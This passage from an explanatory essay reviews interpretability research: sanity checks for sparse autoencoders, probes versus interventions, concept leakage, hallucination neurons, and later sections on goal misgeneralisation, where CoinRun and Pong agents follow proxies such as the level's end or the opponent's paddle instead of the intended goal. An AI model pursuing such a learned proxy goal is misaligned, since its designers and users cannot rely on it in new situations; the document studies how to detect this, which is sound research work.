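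Other results remain significant after the correction. In another experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise positive reviews from BERT's activations. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they weren't significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT at any layer. In a similar comparison for parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better.

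These probes had found a real correlation. A random network still passes on much of the information in its input, including which words a review contains, and words like "terrible" are more common in bad reviews. Similarly, a probe may well be able to read the ball's height from the activations of an untrained Pong network that receives the screen. A feature can therefore easily pass a test with shuffled labels, which checks whether a correlation is due to chance, but fail a test with randomised networks, which checks whether the correlation depends on training.

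Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes, some with learned weights and some with random ones. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well it helped a language model recognise what activates the feature. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The scores fell to about chance when the researchers fed the model random noise in place of each word, so the metric may largely be responding to the text itself.

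However, the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. The networks also differed in a way that an average score does not show. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in random networks mostly responded to only one or a few words.

Lamsiyah and colleagues note that randomising the SAE tests a different part of the pipeline from randomising the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real language models but kept the features' directions or activation patterns at or near their random starting values. The best of these SAEs nearly matched normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for how accurately a single feature could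 identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model's output. Korznikov and colleagues say that, with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

The most successful "near random" version still let each direction move until its cosine similarity with the starting direction fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that leaves plenty of room to learn. With fixed directions, the editing score was only 0.57–0.62. So the high scores don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, but they are poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

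Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly always the most common ones. False discovery control can't recover the missing features, because it only limits errors among the candidates already in the bank.

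Passing a control of this kind is weaker evidence when the control is small. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test that accepts an SAE feature if a particular next word is more than four times as common as usual where the feature is active. The researchers tried the test on 16 fake features, such as random directions and scrambled versions of real ones, and it rejected all 16. But a test that wrongly accepted 17% of fakes would still reject 16 out of 16 about one time in twenty. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, 17% is more than 5,000 features.

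When the researchers removed the contribution of each feature that passed from the model, the effect was specific to the feature's word for only 45% of those they could evaluate. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, likewise point out that controlling selection errors does not test a feature's effect on the output.

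## Does a confirmed link with reward show what drives the model?

Suppose the Pong concept "the ball is above the paddle" has passed every test so far. It was selected without using the test games, and it is still associated with reward after the analyst corrected for every candidate. This confirms the link with reward, but not that the concept drives the agent's moves. Whether it does depends first on which agent the claim is about.

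### Two agents, one list

The concept-based agent's only inputs are the 57 chosen concepts, so as a group they drive its moves by construction. But its policy is a neural network with two layers of 256 units, which puts more than 80,000 weights between the concepts and the moves. Training could easily have left some concepts with almost no influence. An analyst can test a concept's influence by flipping its value, keeping the other 56 fixed and checking whether the move changes.

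This test can create impossible combinations of concepts, because concepts based on the same measurement constrain one another. If the paddle's height is above 0.5, it is also above 0, so flipping only the second answer gives a combination that can't occur in the game. The policy will still produce a move, but nothing in its training shaped that move. Moving the paddle in the simulator and recomputing every concept avoids this problem, but it may change several concepts at once.

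The list of concepts does not prove what drives the original agent, even though that agent's Q-values guided the selection. Raman and colleagues trained the new policy from rewards, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm as the original, and not by copying the original's moves, although they describe the usual aim as distilling an unreadable policy into a readable one. The new policy could therefore reach the same score by playing differently.

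In Delfosse and colleagues' experiments, Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle and agents retrained without it both played well. But an accurate explanation of the second group would have been wrong about the first.

An analyst could run both agents on the same recorded states and count how often they choose the same move. High agreement in normal play would be only weak evidence that they follow the same cues, because an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle would agree nearly all the time. The comparison would be more informative if it included altered games, such as ones where the opponent's paddle freezes.

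### When a concept's value carries more than its name

Even for the new agent, "by construction" holds only if each concept's value encodes exactly what its name describes. A network that detects concepts on the screen usually produces a score between 0 and 1 for each. Suppose the score for "the ball is above the paddle" is 0.99 when the ball is slow and 0.90 when it is fast. A policy that receives this score can respond to the ball's speed, even if no concept on the list describes speed.

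Researchers call this concept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of it using mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *C<sub>i</sub>* be the true value of a concept, *Ĉ<sub>i</sub>* the model's representation of it, and *Y* the label to predict. Task leakage occurs when

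*I*(*Ĉ<sub>i</sub>*; *Y*) > *I*(*C<sub>i</sub>*; *Y*),

so the representation reveals more about the label than the concept itself could. Inter-concept leakage is the same thing with another concept in place of the label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model that should predict "male" has encoded the name of a basketball team in its value for "young".

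Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy and may even raise it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses that increase to measure leakage. If the best possible prediction from the true concept values is right 80% of the time and the model is right 88% of the time, the extra eight points must have come from somewhere other than the concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that round every score to 0 or 1. Rounding removes the fine detail, but the policy can still learn to use the predictors' mistakes if they depend on something else on the screen. In Pong, the concept predictors that Raman and colleagues trained were at least 95% accurate. If all 57 were wrong 5% of the time, almost three values would be wrong on an average frame.

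A predictor can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Espinosa Zarlenga cites earlier work showing that high accuracy on a concept doesn't mean the predictor uses only the relevant part of the image. In Pong, a network could learn to predict whether the ball is above the paddle from the opponent's paddle. The agent's moves would then depend by construction on a concept named after the ball, but the concept's value would come from the opponent's paddle.

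Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having, because concept lists are rarely complete and a model restricted to an incomplete list predicts badly. On this account, leakage is benign if the leaked information makes up for what the concepts lack and each concept keeps its own place in the representation, so that a person can correct it without disturbing the rest. Training encourages this by penalizing wrong predictions made after the true concept values have replaced the model's own.

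In one experiment on the bird photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga gave a model only 22 concepts, plus 500 unnamed activations. With the penalty, it identified the species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model limited to the 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts equally well. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five largest weights belonged to the same concepts in both models, about the same overlap as between two copies of the restricted model trained from different seeds. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore sees no clear sense in which the leaky model is less interpretable.

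That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it doesn't support the claim that the explanation is complete. Accuracy was about 26 percentage points higher with the unnamed activations, and comparing the five largest weights would miss 500 smaller ones that matter together. An explanation that named only the 22 concepts would score as well as before on the usual measures but leave out much of what determined the predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a restricted model explains no more and predicts worse.

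### Real concepts that a model ignores

In an ordinary network, nobody has built the concepts into the computation, so a well-tested concept may have no effect on the output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case from particle physics. IceCube is a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light caused by particles called neutrinos. The paper studies PolarBERT, a network that summarises each event in 256 numbers. A smaller network, called a head, estimates the direction the neutrino came from using only those numbers.

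They trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the summaries and tested the features with unusual care. They split a million events into five separate sets so that they could train the SAE, propose concepts, validate the concepts and test their effects on different data. They also compared events with similar brightness, number of light pulses and direction to check that a feature followed its named concept and not something correlated with it.

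The strongest feature responded to bright events with little noise. On the validation set, it was higher for a random bright, clean event than for a random dim, noisy one 91% of the time, and 79% of the time after the matching. When the researchers removed it, the average error in the estimated direction changed by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees when they removed unrelated features that were active equally often. Replacing the whole summary with an average one moved the estimated direction by 56 degrees. Writing the feature into events that lacked it made no difference either.

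Removing a different feature, which had failed the validation, increased the error substantially, by 15 degrees for bright events and 11 degrees for dim ones. This feature rose with brightness on average but couldn't reliably separate bright events from dim ones. The error grew whether the researchers raised or lowered the feature, so the head probably doesn't use it as a measure of brightness. The feature more likely keeps the summary within the range the head can handle.

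The researchers then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the direction error. This head did use the bright-and-clean feature. So whether the model uses brightness depends on which output is meant.

In many reinforcement learning agents, one shared network feeds both a policy, which chooses moves, and a value estimate, which predicts future reward. A concept linked with reward is useful for that prediction, so it could drive the value estimate without influencing the moves.

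Whether a feature appears causal can also depend on whether the test adds its direction to the activations or removes it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a tiny artificial network whose 22 represented features were known exactly. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 had a closely matching direction, but two of the matched SAE features never activated when the true feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a badly trained SAE, this happened with 17 of the 22. Some of these directions could still change the output when Bal added them to the activations.

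Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a close match, and one of those had no effect. Seven is too few to estimate a rate, but the problem evidently isn't confined to artificially constructed networks.

### Why recordings can't settle it

Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, one can't determine which features matter without interventions. Their result covers correlations, rank tests, probes and any other score computed from recorded activations and outputs, however large the recording.

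In Pong, for example, suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle were always at the same height. Three agents would then behave identically in every recorded game: one that moves to the ball's height, one that moves to the opponent's height, and one that moves to three times the ball's height minus twice the opponent's. If someone then raises the ball by one unit without moving the opponent, the first agent moves up by one, the second stays put, and the third moves up by three.

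For a language model, let *H* be the activations and *F*(*H*) the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(*H*) to the activations. Guo and colleagues want its average effect for small edits, which they call the attribution:

α = expected value of Δ(*H*) · ∇*F*(*H*),

where the gradient ∇*F* gives the output's sensitivity to each activation. The proof constructs a rival model that nobody could distinguish from the real one by observation:

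1. Collect the differences between all pairs of activations that can occur. These differences span some set of directions.
2. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to all of them.
3. Define the rival as *F*<sub>ζ</sub>(*x*) = *F*(*x*) + ζ · (*x* − *x*<sub>1</sub>), where *x*<sub>1</sub> is one of the activations that can occur.
4. For any activation that occurs, *x* − *x*<sub>1</sub> is at right angles to ζ, so the added term is zero. Both models give the same outputs, and every observational score is the same for both.
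5. If the average edit is *ū*, its effect in the rival differs by *ū* · ζ. Unless *ū* lies entirely within the directions from step 1, a suitable ζ makes this difference any size, positive or negative.

The theorem can be applied either to all the activations a model could produce or only to those in a particular sample. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts contained at most 11, so the differences between their activations spanned at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside that span. Recording more prompts would cover more directions, but no number of prompts would reveal a direction in which the model's activations never vary.

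This theorem concerns the model's own outputs, so it addresses whether a link with the model's actions supports a causal claim. A link with reward is even weaker evidence for such a claim.

### Three reasons a probe gets the effect wrong

The theorem doesn't say how wrong an observational prediction will be in practice. To study this, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which predicts the output from how strongly a feature is present, and used its slope to predict the effect of an edit. They call this prediction ρ, and prove that its error is exactly

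ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

Each term has a fairly simple meaning:

- **Stein residual.** A probe fits one slope across all prompts, but the model may respond differently to a small change. If a feature is usually either off or strongly on, and the output is flat near both values, the line between them is steep even though a small edit at either end does nothing.
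- **Omitted-variable term.** When a feature rises naturally, others rise with it, but an edit changes only what it is told to change. If an agent follows the opponent's paddle, a probe on the ball's height gets the credit for the paddle's effect. This term also arises when an edit changes the activations at words the probe never looks at.
- **Edit-gradient covariance.** Removing a feature is a large edit where the feature is strong and no edit where it is absent. Suppose it has strength 10 in a tenth of prompts, and the output is sensitive to it, with a gradient of 1, only in those. The average edit is −1 and the average gradient is 0.1, which suggests an effect of −0.1. The true average effect is −1.

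Guo and colleagues used SAEs to test four language models on tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple sums. They chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. Their main selection method also used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries. These features had therefore been through both statistical safeguards an analyst would normally want, so reusing the data can't explain any remaining disagreement.

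For the selected features, the attribution was typically only about 3–5% of the probe's slope. When the researchers removed single features, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and probes did so in 17–35%.

Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, which helps explain why the figure for probes seems worse than chance. In three of the models, about a third of the selected features had a measurable attribution, but the probe predicted almost none. Almost none of these features were ever active at the last word of the prompt, the only position the probe covered. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects overall.

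In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The selection method had picked 39 features for this task. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%, even though the first edit was four times as large. The gradient approximately predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

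A more systematic comparison tested how well each score picked out the feature with the largest effect when amplified. Attribution ranked that feature first in 16 of 28 cases, the original selection score in three and the probe's slope in one.

For anyone with access to the model's internals, computing a gradient takes little compute, just one backward pass per prompt. The gradient predicts the effects of small edits best. When the researchers pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the prediction was off by more than half for most features, so anyone planning a large intervention has to run it and measure the result.

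### Interventions also need honest statistics

Selection and luck can also distort the results of interventions. A researcher can try many components, stop when the results look good, and report the best one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts standard statistical tools to this situation.

The researcher first declares a target. Let *X* be an input, *I* an intervention, and *Y* a score between 0 and 1. The target is

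θ = expected value of *Y*(*X*, *I*),

averaged over a stated population of inputs and a stated population of interventions. For a concept in the Pong policy, *X* could be a random state from normal play, *I* could flip the concept, and *Y* could be 1 if the move changes and 0 if it doesn't. Then θ is the share of states in which flipping the concept changes the move.

How faithful a smaller network appears can depend on the interventions used to test it. Asiaee cut a layer of a digit-recognising network from 512 units to 256 and tested whether it still behaved like the original. The test replaced some units' values in both networks with values from a different image, then compared the networks' answers. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best of the smaller networks agreed with the original 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, it agreed only 69% of the time. The 99% figure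 is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the interventions.

With the target fixed, the number of runs follows from a standard inequality. To estimate θ to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this gives 3.69/0.005, or about 740 runs. If the move changes in 30% of them, the true share is between 25% and 35%. The runs must be independent, so 740 consecutive frames from one match would not work.

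The 740 runs give a margin of 0.05 only if the researcher fixes that number in advance. Someone who checks the result as it accumulates and stops when it looks good is more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee's alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability, however often anyone looks. The simple version gives the *n*-th interval an error allowance of 6δ/(π²*n*²), and these allowances add up to δ, the total error probability of 0.05. Its margin is about 0.11 after 740 runs and reaches 0.05 after about 4,200.

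A more efficient version tests each possible value of θ by betting against it. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the next score will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%. The interval excludes every value for which the money has grown that much. This works best when the scores vary little. For the network that agreed 99% of the time, Asiaee needed 64 runs to establish agreement of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 using the simple sequence.

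Researchers often want to test more of the interventions that seem likely to reveal a failure. This changes the average response rate, but weighting the results can correct it. Suppose the declared population consists of 90% short moves of the ball and 10% long ones, and the agent responds to 5% of the short moves and 60% of the long ones. The true average is 10.5%. If the researcher makes 55% of the moves long, the unweighted average is about 35%. To recover 10.5%, the researcher multiplies each result by its declared probability divided by the probability actually used, which is 0.10/0.55 for long moves and 0.90/0.45 for short ones, and then takes the average.

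Asiaee draws a fixed share of interventions from the declared population so that no weight becomes huge. Targeted sampling finds failures sooner, but it can take longer to confirm a good result. In the example that needed 64 runs, targeted sampling took 131.

A researcher who scans many candidates and reports the best has to correct for all of them, for instance with a Bonferroni correction. For 228 Pong concepts, this raises the number of runs needed per concept from 740 to about 1,820, or some 416,000 runs in total. That is feasible for a small policy in a simulator but not for a large language model.

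Asiaee says that none of this shows whether the chosen score captures the right idea of a cause. The method estimates the effect of a stated intervention. It does not establish that the explanation describes the model's actual mechanism, and several explanations may pass the same test. In GPT-2 small, for example, Asiaee tested circuits for completing the sentence about Mary and John. Circuits with between three and 13 attention heads all restored 96% to 97% of the behaviour.

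### One explanation among many

A concept-based policy that plays well shows that an agent can play well with the concepts on its list, but not that it needs those particular concepts. If each of the 57 Pong concepts had just one near-duplicate outside the list, there would be 2<sup>57</sup> (more than 10<sup>17</sup>) lists that should work about equally well.

A fair comparison therefore includes random lists. An analyst could train policies on 19 random lists of 57 concepts. If the selected list were no better than a random one, it would beat all 19 only one time in 20. The analyst could also replace each selected concept with its closest neighbour in the bank and retrain. If the random lists do badly but the neighbours do as well as the selected concepts, the list reflects something important about the game, but the particular names on it mean little. If the random lists also do well,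 as random directions did for the reward model in SparseRM, the score is hardly evidence for the list.

Alternatives can also arise without near-duplicates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every valid explanation of networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

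They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in a circuit a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. Each circuit had about 536 such explanations on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. For each algorithm, the researchers looked for neurons that could correspond to its intermediate steps. They then changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and required the outputs to match every time. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements altogether. So even a perfect score on a causal test didn't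 show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was carried out.

As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues say the problem might not carry over from toy networks to large language models, though they think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why.

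Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation may not need to be the only one if it predicts what a model will do and lets people control it. This seems right as long as the competing explanations give the same predictions in the situations people care about. In Pong, "follows the ball" and "follows the opponent's paddle" give different predictions once the opponent freezes, and anyone relying on the agent then needs to know which is true.

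### Neurons for hallucination

A recent dispute about language models shows that prediction, causation and uniqueness don't always occur together. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported a very small set of neurons that predict and help cause hallucinations, which are answers that the facts don't support. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues re-examined the claim in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B.

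The researchers asked each question ten times and kept only those the model got right every time or never. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activity of 348,160 neurons, using a lasso penalty that left only a handful. With nine neurons, Gemma's classifier scored 0.81 on general trivia, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.97 on biomedical questions with eight neurons, but only 0.63 on a set of web searches with four. The neurons clearly carry information about hallucination, at least on the first two sets.

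The evidence that the nine neurons cause false answers is weaker. Switching them off lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop is specific to the chosen neurons, and the significance test didn't cover that difference. Switching off neurons that cause false answers also ought to raise accuracy, not lower it. Doubling their activity lowered accuracy slightly too. As with the neutrino feature that did damage in both directions, changing these neurons may simply make the model work worse. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect, but acknowledge that they didn't check for general damage to the model's abilities.

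Their evidence against uniqueness is much stronger. They tested 22 selected neurons across the three sets of questions, and 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier hadn't selected. When they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the average overlap between two lists was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the questions. Overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear on at least one of the lists, so two lists of nine that share six score 0.5. When they used a different penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons instead of picking one, at most a quarter of the original neurons ranked at the top.

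No neuron appeared on the lists for all three sets of questions. Yet a classifier trained on one set always did better than guessing on the others, with scores from 0.63 to 0.87. The signal is evidently spread over many neurons, and the lasso selects a few of them, partly by chance.

Any of the lists may be good enough to detect hallucinations. The choice of list matters much more to a developer who hopes to stop hallucinations by deleting nine neurons, because other neurons correlated with those nine would remain.

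## What does a selector that knows the intended goal leave out?

Every test so far starts from a concept that a selector has already proposed, so a concept that drives the agent goes untested if the selector leaves it out. A selector that knows only the reward rule doesn't change the error rates of later tests, but it tends to propose concepts that matter for the intended goal. It may therefore miss what the agent learned to follow, if that merely coincided with the intended goal in training.

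### A coin at the end of a corridor

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of ten squares. Each episode lasts 20 steps and starts with the agent on a random square. The coin always lies on square 10, and the agent earns a point for every step it spends there. After training, the agent moves right until it reaches square 10 and then stays there.

A language model given the reward rule proposes the concept "the coin is to the right", and an analyst tests it on 1,000 new episodes, a total of 20,000 steps. The concept correctly predicts the agent's action at every step. The agent moves right whenever the coin is to its right, which happens in about 4,500 steps, and stays put in the other 15,500.

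The concept "there is open space to the right" does too, but the language model never proposed it. The two concepts have the same value on every square, so no statistic computed from these episodes can separate them, and collecting more episodes wouldn't help.

The analyst can separate them by putting the coin on a random square, which gives 100 possible combinations of starting squares for the agent and the coin. The coin is to the agent's right in 45 of them, and the agent has open space to its right in 90. So an agent that follows the coin first moves right in 45% of games, and an agent that follows open space does so in 90%. One game in which the two concepts disagree is enough to tell these agents apart, and five random placements have a 95% chance of including such a game.

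### What happened in CoinRun

The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program can generate any number of levels.

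In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. The variety of levels didn't prevent it, because the coin was in the same place in every training level.

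Moving the coin ruled out one explanation but left at least two others. The agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish between these, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right, which supports the first explanation.

The agents also produced a value estimate to guide their training. Across 950 images, this estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, although the agent then kept moving. A selector using these estimates might well choose the concept "the end wall is near", while one using the agent's moves might choose "there is open space to the right". An agent's own value estimates can therefore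 point to the wrong concept for its moves.

In a second game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When Langosco and colleagues replaced it with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A selector that knew the goal might have proposed the concept "the line is nearby", which would not have distinguished following a shape from following a colour.

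In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A selector that knew the reward rule would almost certainly have proposed keys as a concept, but a reader would have assumed the agent valued them only for opening chests. A list of concepts can therefore include the right one and still mislead readers about its role in the agent's behavior.

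### When success is accidental

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, later measured how often a CoinRun agent gets the coin by accident. They trained a standard agent with the coin always at the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.5%, so most of the agent's successes could have been accidental. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be luck. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. They also watched it jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

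A little variety in training can sharply reduce goal misgeneralisation, as Langosco and colleagues found when they placed coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues always put a maze's reward somewhere near the upper right corner, their agents kept using location as a cue until the region where the reward could appear was quite large.

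Langosco and colleagues also describe a formal way to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. If *R* is a possible goal and τ a recorded path, then

Pr(*R* | τ) ∝ Pr(τ | *R*) × Pr(*R*).

Each recorded path in the corridor is equally likely whether the goal is "reach the coin" or "reach the right-hand end", so the paths don't change which goal is more plausible. A goal that nobody listed has a prior probability of zero, and its probability stays at zero whatever the agent does. Langosco and colleagues could apply the method to a small grid because they listed every accessible square as a possible goal, including the wrong one, but nobody can write such a list for a complex game.

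### The opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents the properties of every object and the relations between them, so the concept that exposed the shortcut in Pong, the vertical distance between the two paddles, was available from the start. The opponent's paddle is nearly always at the same height as the ball, and it may be the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

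The scores in ordinary Pong did not reveal the problem. Agents with all the concepts averaged 17.2, while agents retrained without the opponent and some irrelevant concepts, such as colour, averaged 17.5. Ordinary network agents averaged 16.4 and a random player averaged −20.7. The shortcut affected performance only when Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent.

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) give scores for the gentler test, in which the opponent freezes while the ball travels towards the agent. The game's source code isn't public, so they froze the opponent by overwriting its position in the game's memory.

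| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| Network trained with the freezing opponent | not reported | 18.1 |
| People who practised ordinary Pong | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random player | not reported | −20.1 |

The other players' scores help explain the first network's collapse. The second network scored 18.1, which shows that an agent can master the altered game. People did about as well as before, which suggests that the change didn't make the game harder, although as few as three people may have played. The first network still beat the random player, so it may respond somewhat to the ball. Alternatively, the frozen paddle may still give a rough idea of the ball's height, because it stays where it last hit the ball.

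### Would a reward-guided selector have kept the paddle?

Raman and colleagues included several concepts about the opponent in their Pong bank. They published a breakdown of the concepts DRS selected for MiniGrid but did not publish one for Pong, so it is unclear whether DRS kept any of the opponent concepts.

DRS would probably select concepts about the opponent's paddle. The paddle's position predicts reward in ordinary play because the paddle tracks the ball. It also affects reward directly, since a player scores by sending the ball where the opponent can't reach it. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that a Pong agent perfected a "kill shot" towards the upper or lower part of the screen that the built-in opponent couldn't return. DRS also has to separate most pairs of states in which the trained agent moves differently. If that agent follows the opponent's paddle, concepts about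 the paddle should separate those pairs especially well.

A selector gains little by keeping two concepts that are true in nearly the same frames. Suppose "the ball is in the upper half" and "the opponent's paddle is in the upper half" are each true half the time and agree in 98% of frames. The ball concept separates 50% of all pairs of frames, and adding the paddle concept separates only about 2% more. If the selector picks the paddle concept first, the ball concept adds equally little. With room for 57 concepts, the selector may well keep both, but with room for five it may drop one, and which one it drops may depend on chance.

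A language model that knows only the reward rule is more likely to leave out the opponent's paddle, since it would probably start with the ball and the agent's own paddle. If it did include the opponent's paddle, the obvious reason would be to help explain how the agent aims. People would then read "the opponent's paddle is high" as a sign that the agent shoots low, when the agent actually uses that paddle's position to find the ball.

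A selector with reward data would probably keep some concept about the opponent, at least on a long list. That is an advantage over a selector with only the rule, although using reward data creates statistical problems that using the rule alone avoids. The advantage only matters if someone then investigates what the concept does.

The effect of omitting a concept depends on what the list is for. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent and retrained, the new agent couldn't use the shortcut. If they had instead removed the opponent from an explanation of the original network, the network would still have used the shortcut, but the explanation would not have shown it.

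### A second selector that doesn't know the goal

One remedy is a second selector that doesn't know the reward. An analyst could show a language model recordings of the agent's moves, without the score or the game's title, and ask what the agent seems to respond to. Concepts that appear only in its answer would be good candidates for an intervention. The model would probably recognise Pong and guess the goal, so the analyst might have to redraw the paddles and ball as unfamiliar shapes.

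A selector that doesn't know the reward can easily miss something important. The variance selector, for example, ranks yes-or-no concepts highest when they are true in about half the frames. A concept that is true in a share *p* of frames has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01. A situation that arises in one frame out of 100 would therefore rank near the bottom, even though it might decide the game.

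Raman and colleagues' results also favour using the reward, especially when the list is short. When only seven of MiniGrid's 44 concepts could be chosen, DRS improved performance by 96%. In Glucose, it beat every alternative by 24% with three concepts and by 131% with ten. A person who has time to examine only seven concepts is poorly served if most of them are irrelevant.

But those comparisons measure how well a new agent plays the original game, so they favour a selector that knows what the game rewards. They don't measure whether a selector finds concepts that explain an existing agent's mistakes. To explain those mistakes, it makes sense to reserve some of the list for concepts chosen without knowledge of the reward.

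An analyst can also search the bank for coincidences without using the reward. The 228 Pong concepts form 25,878 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly. Many pairs will agree because both concepts describe the same measurement. The interesting pairs describe different objects, such as the ball and the opponent's paddle, or the coin and the end wall. Each of these suggests a change to the game that would separate the two. The search can find a pair only if both concepts are in the bank.

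### Features learned without labels

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can supply concepts that nobody thought to include in a concept bank. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want. They cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks for which researchers had specified the concept in advance, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers built on SAE features did no better on these tasks than ones built directly on the language model's activations.

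Peng and colleagues give an example of discovery from research on a language model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active as soon as the first line was complete, which suggested that the model was planning the rhyme, and further interventions confirmed this. A selector that knew only that the task was to write a couplet might never have proposed the concept of a planned final word.

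In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, Nick and Lily tested whether SAE features could reveal correlations that nobody had specified. They hid texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, in a collection of 10,000 texts, then looked for pairs of features that had dissimilar meanings but occurred together unusually often. They found relevant pairs even when only about ten texts contained the combination. A language model that read the whole collection looking for interesting correlations did not find the combinations reliably.

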